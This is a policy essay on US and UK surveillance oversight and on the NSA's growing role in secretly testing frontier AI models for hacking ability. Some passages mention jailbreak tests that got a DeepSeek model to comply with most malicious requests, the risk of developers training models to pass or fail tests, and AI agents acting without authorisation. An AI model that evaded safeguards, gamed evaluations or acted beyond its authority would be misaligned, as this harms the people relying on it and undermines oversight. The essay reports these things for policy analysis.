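Britain kept its cyber defenders inside GCHQ but gave them a public-facing organisation, the National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in October 2016. The centre has its own chief executive, publishes advice and helps companies after attacks. In 2019 it reported a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malware spread from machine to machine, as WannaCry had. Supporters of this arrangement say the centre can draw on GCHQ's secret knowledge of what attackers are doing, which a separate agency might not get. The drawback is that companies that ask the centre for help are also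 dealing with an intelligence agency.

GCHQ published its own equities process in November 2018. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the committee that handles the hardest cases, so a defender has more formal power in Britain than in the United States. The public still can't check GCHQ's decisions. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is independent of GCHQ, can examine them, including decisions to keep a flaw secret, so the public doesn't have to rely only on GCHQ's word.

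## The Section 702 renewals, the 2026 lapse and the state of oversight

Unlike Britain's surveillance act of 2016, Section 702, the American law behind PRISM and upstream collection, has an expiry date, so Congress must decide every few years whether the law's safeguards are good enough. Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024, both times without requiring a warrant to search the data for Americans' messages, but let it lapse in June 2026.

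The 2018 renewal was the first since the leaks. The House rejected a warrant requirement by 233 votes to 183, and the law that passed that January ran to the end of 2023. *U.S. Ex Parte Submission of Reauthorization Certifications* (2018), a government filing to the surveillance court, highlights two changes. The law banned the collection of messages "about" a target, which the NSA had already given up in 2017, and required each agency to write rules for searching the data. Congress also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases, but official statistics for the next five years record no such orders.

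### What the court found in the FBI's searches

Most of the later argument has been about US-person queries, which are searches of Section 702 data for an American's communications. "US person" includes permanent residents and American companies as well as citizens. The FBI's rules required each of these searches to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

Judge James Boasberg's October 2018 opinion faulted the FBI for not recording which searches concerned Americans. It also described how, in March 2017, the FBI ran searches on more than 70,000 email addresses, telephone numbers and similar identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems, although its lawyers had advised against doing so without their approval. The FBI ran about 3.1 million searches that year on one system alone, while the other agencies together used about 7,500 search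 terms linked to Americans.

Another opinion, written in April 2022 and published by the government in May 2023, put the number of improper FBI searches at more than 278,000. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient foreign connection. Agents had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of 2020, and for suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

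Many of these searches were careless rather than malicious. The FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, so some agents may not have realised they were searching it. In 2021 the FBI reversed the default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. US-person queries then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The new default probably did more to protect Americans than anything in the 2018 law.

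### The tied vote of 2024

Congress could not agree on a renewal by the end of 2023, so it used the annual defence bill to extend the law until April 2024. On 12 April, the House voted on an amendment that would have required a warrant for US-person queries, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some searches for malicious software. The vote tied at 212 to 212, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour, so the amendment failed.

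The law that passed, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, ran for two years. It required a supervisor or lawyer at the FBI to approve each US-person query and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, counts more than fifty reforms in it. But Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who testified to Congress that January, points out that the act also widened the government's power to compel help with surveillance, so that it covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

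### One search, with and without a warrant

The case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident living in Brooklyn, shows what a warrant would change. The government was collecting the emails of foreigners abroad under Section 702, including some to or from him. Over many months in 2011, agents searched the stored data using terms linked to Hasbajrami, without having to ask a judge or show that he had probably done anything wrong. Police arrested him that September as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702.

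If agents had wanted to wiretap Hasbajrami directly, they would have needed to persuade the surveillance court that he was probably an agent of a foreign power. Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that agents should need similar grounds to search a database for his messages. An appeal court found in 2019 that collecting the emails was lawful but that searching them for an American was a separate act, which had to be reasonable in itself. It compared the search to police looking through a phone they have lawfully seized, for which the Supreme Court requires a warrant. In early 2025, district judge LaShann DeArcy Hall applied that reasoning and became the first judge to hold that such searches generally need a warrant, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains. Without that requirement, she wrote, the government could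 build up a store of Americans' messages and search it on demand.

A warrant also leaves a record that someone can check. Opponents of a warrant requirement often cite the error-ridden applications to wiretap Carter Page, which judges had approved. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step argues that this example supports the requirement: an inspector could find the errors because officials had sworn to a written application, whereas nobody swears to anything before a query.

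The government replies that it already has the emails lawfully. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a second permission to look at them for a different purpose would be a mistake. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence adds that a query is often the first step in investigating a threat, when agents don't yet have probable cause, so a warrant rule would require the evidence that the search is meant to find. Many queries also concern Americans whom foreign hackers or spies have targeted. The FBI could never show probable cause against these people, because they have done nothing wrong.

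Exceptions for consent and emergencies would answer much of this objection, though they would not help if the FBI didn't yet know whom to ask. They would not have covered Hasbajrami, but DeArcy Hall found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated that investigation, given how long the searches went on. That leaves early searches for people against whom the FBI has little evidence. These may occasionally stop an attack, but they are also the most likely to intrude on the innocent, and a warrant is supposed to prevent them. The main disagreement is over whether Americans lose that protection because the government was lawfully monitoring the person they wrote to.

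Workload is a weaker objection to a warrant requirement than it used to be. Reviewing twenty queries a day, the 2025 average, would still add a lot of work for a court that has recently handled a few hundred individual surveillance applications a year, but Congress could add judges. The courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant. The surveillance court held in 2024 that it does not, and Judge DeArcy Hall allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed the rules of the time. His case was back before the appeals court in March 2026.

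### How the law lapsed

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump, who had opposed it under Biden, asked for an 18-month renewal without changes. Republican defectors defeated that and a five-year version, and on 17 April Congress extended Section 702 by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). On 30 April the House approved a second extension, of 45 days, by 261 votes to 111 (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

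The day before, the House had passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve each US-person query and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review it. It also included criminal penalties for deliberate misuse, but it did not require a warrant. Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. On 5 June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

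By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. House Democrats refused to support any extension unless he withdrew Pulte. According to Locke Step, the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, and nineteen Republicans voted no because it lacked a warrant requirement. The law expired on 12 June.

Collection continued despite the lapse. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 act keeps existing court approvals and orders to companies in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and they keep their protection from lawsuits. The court interpreted similar wording the same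 way in 2008, when the government asked it to make a company comply after an earlier law had expired.

After March the government would generally need a separate probable-cause order for each target. It had 349,823 targets in 2025, so collection on that scale would be impossible. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. But FISA is, by its own terms, the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance inside the country, so a president who issued such an order would reopen the argument over Bush's warrantless programme.

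Officials had warned of serious harm if the law lapsed, and some telephone companies had indicated that they might stop cooperating. In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that there had been no substantial decline in the communications collected. Collection held up because the March approval was still in force, so it is weak evidence of how much the country would lose without Section 702. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on information collected under the law. Like the 54 plots cited in 2013, that figure counts contributions from Section 702 whether or not they were indispensable.

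### The ruling nobody could read

The surveillance court issued an opinion with its March 2026 approval, which the government has kept secret. The opinion reportedly concerns filters, which let an analyst open a foreign target's messages and narrow them to those involving one other person. If that person is American, filtering gives much the same result as a US-person query. But if the FBI doesn't treat filtering as a query, it doesn't have to approve, record or count it. Goitein had told Congress in January that the true number of searches "may be much higher" than the published one, because the FBI had failed to track them all. The reliability of the steep fall in the published number since 2022 therefore depends on how the FBI defines a search.

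In April, while Congress was still debating renewal, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked for the opinion to be released within 15 days. The legal deadline for declassifying it passed on 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) drew attention to the delay eleven days later, and senators wrote a letter about the ruling in October. According to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff describe the ruling as one about the warrantless methods analysts may use to read what Americans have written. Macon also attributes the 278,000 improper searches to this ruling, but that number comes from the 2022 opinion.

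The USA FREEDOM Act was supposed to ensure that voters would not again have to wait years to learn how a judge had interpreted a surveillance law. Officials may be right to protect some technical details in the March opinion, but by early December they had not released even a redacted version or a summary.

### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new members arrived in January. Himes, who was about to become chairman of the House intelligence committee, urged Republicans to "take the win", saying a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702". Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes a joint letter in which the attorney general, the CIA director and Clayton asked Congress for renewal.

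Senator Mike Rounds proposed adding it to the defence bill, as Congress had done in 2023, because there was no time for a separate debate. On 12 November, 27 civil society groups objected that this would deny members a vote on the warrant. They had a good point, since few members will reject a whole defence bill over one surveillance clause. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed the idea, and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that any renewal could pass that year.

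Congress had still not restored the law in the first days of December. Negotiators had not published the final defence bill, but Eastland reported on 4 December that it could appear within days (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Leaders were also considering combining it with a government funding bill (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). The House planned to sit until 17 December and the Senate until the 18th.

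### Distrust of the agencies and distrust of Trump

The immediate cause of the lapse was Pulte's appointment, not a delayed reaction to the Snowden leaks. In 2024, 147 House Democrats had voted to renew the law. By April 2026, some past supporters were hesitating because they did not trust the Trump administration with it, Grayer (2026) reported for CNN in *FISA*. Democratic support collapsed when Trump chose Pulte, then partly recovered, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Himes had supported renewal in April and objected only while Pulte was in charge.

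The demand for a warrant is older and depends much less on who is president. It won 183 votes in the House in 2018, under Trump, and 212 in 2024, under Biden. In 2026 some Republicans held out for it against a president of their own party. It is more plausibly a legacy of the 2013 leaks, because they led to the law under which the government published the court's later findings. But many Republicans came to distrust the FBI over Carter Page, and the searches for protesters and campaign donors would have angered people who had never heard of Snowden.

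In a letter to Democratic leaders, 80 groups wrote that civil liberties "cannot depend on who occupies the White House". Few defenders of Section 702 would disagree in principle. They argue that its overseers protect Americans whoever is president, and that argument has become harder to make since January 2025.

### The overseers

That month the White House dismissed all three Democratic members of PCLOB, the privacy oversight board. Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc had formed the majority that recommended in 2023 requiring the surveillance court's approval for each US-person query. The only remaining member, Beth Williams, had dissented. No evidence has emerged that they were dismissed for that recommendation, and the administration removed Democrats from many other bodies that year. The dismissals left PCLOB short of the three members it needs for a quorum, and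 without a quorum it cannot issue reports as a board or open new investigations.

Felten and LeBlanc sued. Board members have six-year terms, but the law doesn't specify whether the president can dismiss them early. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's telephone searches in 2009 as a surveillance court judge, ruled the dismissals illegal. He reasoned that the board could not oversee the executive if the president could remove its members at will. An appeals court suspended his ruling in July while it considered the case.

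In 2025, the FBI also closed an office that had monitored abuses of Section 702, as Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) notes. Himes still calls Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme and has said that he has seen "zero evidence of abuse". He may well have seen none, but with that office closed and PCLOB unable to investigate, he is less likely to see any abuse that occurs.

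### The effect on Europe

PCLOB matters to Europeans because of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which replaced the two data-transfer arrangements that the EU's top court struck down in the Schrems cases. The framework depends on an executive order that Biden signed in October 2022. Under the order, the attorney general consults PCLOB when choosing judges for the Data Protection Review Court, which hears foreigners' complaints. PCLOB is also supposed to review each year whether the complaints system works.

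Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent, because it belongs to the executive branch, and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected both arguments in September 2025. It noted that the attorney general could dismiss the judges only for cause, and held that judicial review after collection was enough.

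However, the General Court assessed American law as it stood when the European Commission approved the framework in July 2023. PCLOB had its full powers then, and the 2025 dismissals could not count against the Commission's decision. The court left it to the Commission to suspend or change the framework if the protections weakened. In October 2025, Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has been stricter in the past.

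His case exposes a weakness in the American promises to Europe. A later president can revoke Biden's order without a vote in Congress, and Trump removed most of PCLOB's members in a few days. The warrant requirement Congress is debating would not help Europeans, because it would cover only searches for Americans. Europeans can reasonably worry about this even if they believe the NSA is following the current rules.

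### Britain's order to Apple

Encryption protects people without requiring them to trust an overseer, which is partly why engineers turned to it after 2013. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection extends end-to-end encryption to customers' cloud backups, so Apple cannot hand over the contents of those backups under Section 702 or any other law.

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted backups, including those of customers outside Britain. The Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers issue such a demand, called a technical capability notice, and forbids the company to disclose it. Parliament had debated this power in public, but voters and Apple's customers did not learn of the order until The Washington Post revealed it the next month.

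A senior judge has to approve each notice, and the government argues that police need access to investigate terrorism and child abuse. The argument is serious because a backup may contain the only surviving evidence. But Apple can't build access that only British police with a warrant could use. Other people can exploit access built for the authorities, as Chinese hackers did in 2024 when they broke into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

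Apple did not build the back door. In February 2025 it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and it challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. Wyden and other members of Congress had complained that a British back door would endanger Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand.

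According to the Financial Times, the British government issued a new order in September 2025 that sought access only to the backups of people in Britain.

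## How AI model evaluation moved towards the intelligence agencies

Apple fought Britain's secret order before a tribunal, but the companies that build the most advanced AI models have mostly cooperated with governments, letting officials test models before release. Civilian institutes ran these tests at first, with some help from intelligence agencies. In June 2026 an American executive order made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need the government's attention.

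Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and counting how often it succeeds. They often want a version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

### From safety to security

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, mainly to help the government and defence contractors protect AI systems from theft and tampering. That November, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test frontier models, the most capable of their time. Britain put its institute in the science ministry, and the United States put its own in NIST.

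In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that divided the American work of evaluating AI models. It made the institute at NIST the companies' main point of contact and had it test models they volunteered. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of how far a model could help with cyber attacks. A month later the government set up a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which NIST's institute chaired and which included the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies. The NSA's classified testing therefore began under Biden, but a civilian body led the work as a whole.

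Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June and was told to look at "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both had tested for these dangers from the start, so their priorities changed more than their methods.

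### Five developers and forty evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let NIST test their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with testing agreements to five. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

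The public saw little of this work. The first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's best-known public reports were about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI could download and test these models without anyone's agreement. In September 2025 it reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Anyone choosing a model could use such a result, and other researchers could try to repeat the test.

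CAISI was also small and unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

### What the June order requires

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than people could repair them, so the company withheld it from the public and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic estimated that others would have similar tools within 6 to 24 months. Officials drafted an order on such models, but President Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's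 *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes three departments responsible for a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The departments are the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber agency, CISA). They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

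The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This most naturally means that the director sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) took the sentence to mean that the director also decides when to share the assessments. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.

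NIST is not on that list, although the departments must consult it when they design the process. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The law lets NIST decide on ordinary computer security standards after consulting the NSA, but the NSA decides on covered models and need not consult NIST.

The rest of the arrangement is voluntary. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October and to the public some weeks later. During development, it can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and software firms get it. Breaking Defense described the 30 days as coming before publication, but under the order they come before release to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen earlier. The company and the government then choose those partners together.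 This gives officials a say in who can use a powerful hacking tool first, and the order's only criteria for the choice are promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

Companies receive some protection in return, because government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use". A strict limit on use could stop the NSA from spying with a model it had received for testing. The order leaves such details to the framework that officials were to design by 1 August.

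Another section of the order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and others, and with voluntary help from companies. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those it finds and get the most urgent patches out first. The order does not explain how the clearinghouse fits with the vulnerabilities equities process, in which the NSA can argue for keeping a flaw secret.

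The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but a company cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, objected that the NSA makes the decision with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right about the text, which gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

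The label has few direct consequences, but a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined to volunteer a model that the NSA had designated. The ban on licensing applies only to one section of one order, and the administration has compelled companies by other means. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

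### The end of CAISI's public test results

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Budd wrote on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The government has not released any such instruction, so press reports are the only source for its existence and wording.

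There is stronger evidence that CAISI then stopped publishing. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre no longer published its research.

Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help outside researchers build better tests and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. If the reported instruction covers all models, it also prevents the government from publicising weaknesses in Chinese ones. A wish to protect American companies' secrets would not easily explain that.

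NIST still publishes some work on AI. In July it announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In November it published the findings of a workshop on AI incidents attended by more than 400 people (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). These publications can help companies run their own systems more safely, but they don't include the results of government tests on particular frontier models.

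### The unpublished framework

The deadline for the voluntary framework passed on 1 August without a public text. A few days later, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders know what the order told officials to put in the framework but haven't seen the text, so they can't tell whether it limits the NSA's use of the models.

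The press did report one rule. In August the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude models with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), which relays a report by Nextgov/FCW. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private.

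The exemption removes a burden from companies that publish their weights, and the NSA can test those models after release. But testing before release would be especially useful if an open-weight model turned out to be very good at hacking, because its developer could not recall it and users could strip out its safeguards. It is unclear whether the NSA's director could still designate such a model as covered, since the order makes no exception for open weights.

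On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a public event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He confirmed that it was talking to developers about the testing programme. He did not name any company, confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model or say whether the programme was fully running.

### A tester that is also a customer

Kosiba spoke about acquiring models as well as testing them. He said the pace of improvement was pushing the NSA to adopt the technology faster, and promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that its use was legal. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days after the June order, makes adoption official policy. It directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also directs the NSA's AI Security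 Center and other bodies to help companies secure their data centres and technology.

Press reports suggest that the NSA had already started. In April Axios reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Indian Express, *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*). The report was surprising because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* explains that the Pentagon had demanded access to Anthropic's models for "all legal purposes" and Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House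 imposes limits*).

General Joshua Rudd directs both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Politico reported that he had created a task force from both organisations to put commercial models on their most secret networks, and that much of the expertise came from the AI Security Center. In The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, a former deputy head of Cyber Command says AI is becoming essential for attack as well as defence.

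The officer who decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking therefore also leads two organisations that want models with strong hacking abilities. This needn't bias the test, since both jobs require an accurate measurement. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect later decisions, such as how long the government keeps a model to itself, which partners get it early and how quickly those partners hear about the flaws it finds.

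### The case for secrecy and for the NSA

The order gives only a general justification, that advanced AI brings new national security concerns that require agencies to act together. It does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified, but there are several likely reasons. A good test of hacking ability may include real flaws that nobody has fixed, or techniques that the NSA uses itself. If developers could see the questions, they could train their models to pass or to fail. Foreign spies would also learn which company to steal from if it were announced that an unreleased model had crossed the threshold.

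The NSA is an obvious choice for this work because few other parts of the government know as much about breaking into computers, and it already has the cleared staff and secure networks that such tests need. CAISI, with $10 million a year, could hardly build the same abilities quickly. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access to models could help officials find dangers sooner, but warns that collecting sensitive details about them in federal systems would attract attackers.

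These reasons support keeping test questions secret better than they support keeping results secret. An evaluator can withhold its questions and still publish the scores, much as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Some results probably need to stay secret until companies have patched the flaws a model found, but this argument weakens as the patches go out. It also doesn't apply to the framework's general rules, which contain no flaws to exploit.

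According to the Associated Press's summary, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, suspects that the administration is presenting model safety as a security matter that requires "executive discretion and secrecy". In the fuller version of the AP's November story, carried by HeadTopics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, he says officials should explain such decisions publicly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for "verifiable evidence" instead of "institutional faith" when AI has high-stakes effects.

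### The Super Intelligence Force

The intelligence agencies' influence grew again in the autumn. On 29 September Trump ordered departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

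The Washington Post reported that the intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The force Clayton was named to lead is only partly an intelligence body. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation, and has cited the way regulators handle risk in banking and securities as an example to follow. In public he has emphasized competition, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026).

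The White House at first released little detail about the force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays press accounts of its charter, which gives it 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get round their safeguards. It adopted the charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report should therefore be ready in the first half of February 2027, but the exact date depends on whether the 120 days run from Trump's announcement or from the charter.

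The force has so far relied on pressure and voluntary commitments. At the start, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December its members met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. The White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January (dates from CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Democratic Representative Lori Trahan had complained in October that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

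On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a new kind of incident, in which the AI system causes the harm rather than being its target. An example would be an agent that makes an unauthorised payment without being told to. The NSA can evidently help write useful public guidance on AI, and companies can judge this advice on its merits, which they cannot do with the classified benchmark.

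CAISI's own independence is less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, both of which OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give it. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

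### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also works closely with intelligence agencies. It grew out of a 2023 task force whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, and it cooperates with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Axios reported that Britain's intelligence services had access to Mythos Preview through the institute, so they apparently benefit from the institute's dealings with developers, much as the NSA wants to benefit from its own dealings with them.

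But the institute answers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it still publishes test results. In December 2025 it reported on more than 30 models it had tested. The best models could complete about half of the hacking tasks it rated as suitable for an apprentice, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so other researchers can examine its methods and use them on their own models.

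The institute withholds details that could help attackers or expose a developer's secrets, and like CAISI, it cannot force a company to hand over a model. But it still publishes reports, which weakens the claim that a government must stop publishing if it wants to test dangerous abilities or keep developers' cooperation. The reports do not show what Britain's intelligence services do with the models they can access through the institute.

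## What the Snowden episode implies for AI risk work done in secret

Britain's intelligence services get access to new AI models through a civilian institute, but in the United States the NSA judges the models itself. The Snowden disclosures give people a reason to be suspicious of the American arrangement. The argument has four premises:

1. An agency that gains from a weakness is a doubtful judge of whether to fix it.
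2. Secrecy hides this conflict of interest from the people who could correct it.
3. When the conflict comes to light, people stop trusting the agency's honest work too.
4. A spy agency that tests AI models for hacking ability has the same conflict, because the ability is both a danger and a useful tool.

If all four are true, outsiders have good reason to doubt the NSA's secret tests, and a later scandal could discredit even the accurate ones.

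Two critics of official secrecy reach similar conclusions using different arguments. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) objects that the June order lacks the published criteria and reviewable records that the government uses when it approves drugs or checks the safety of cars. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay that previews her 2025 book of the same name, the law professor Ashley Deeks warns that agencies are using AI systems nobody fully understands to make decisions that outsiders can't see. Neither piece mentions Snowden, and Deeks writes mainly about agencies using AI, not testing it. Kostyuk and Landau studied how the disclosures affected trust, but in the field of cryptography. Applying the lessons of 2013 to the NSA's AI tests is therefore an inference from the record, which supports some of the premises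 better than others.

### Judging a weakness you can use

An agency can make bad decisions about software flaws without being dishonest. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 units to spies and would cause 100 units of harm if criminals exploited it, and there is a 20 percent chance that criminals will find it. The expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so the country would be better off with the flaw fixed. But most of the harm would fall on hospitals and companies. If the agency gives the harm only 40 percent of its true weight, it will count it as 8 units and keep the flaw secret. It will make the same mistake with any flaw that has the same expected harm and is worth between 8 and 20 units to spies.

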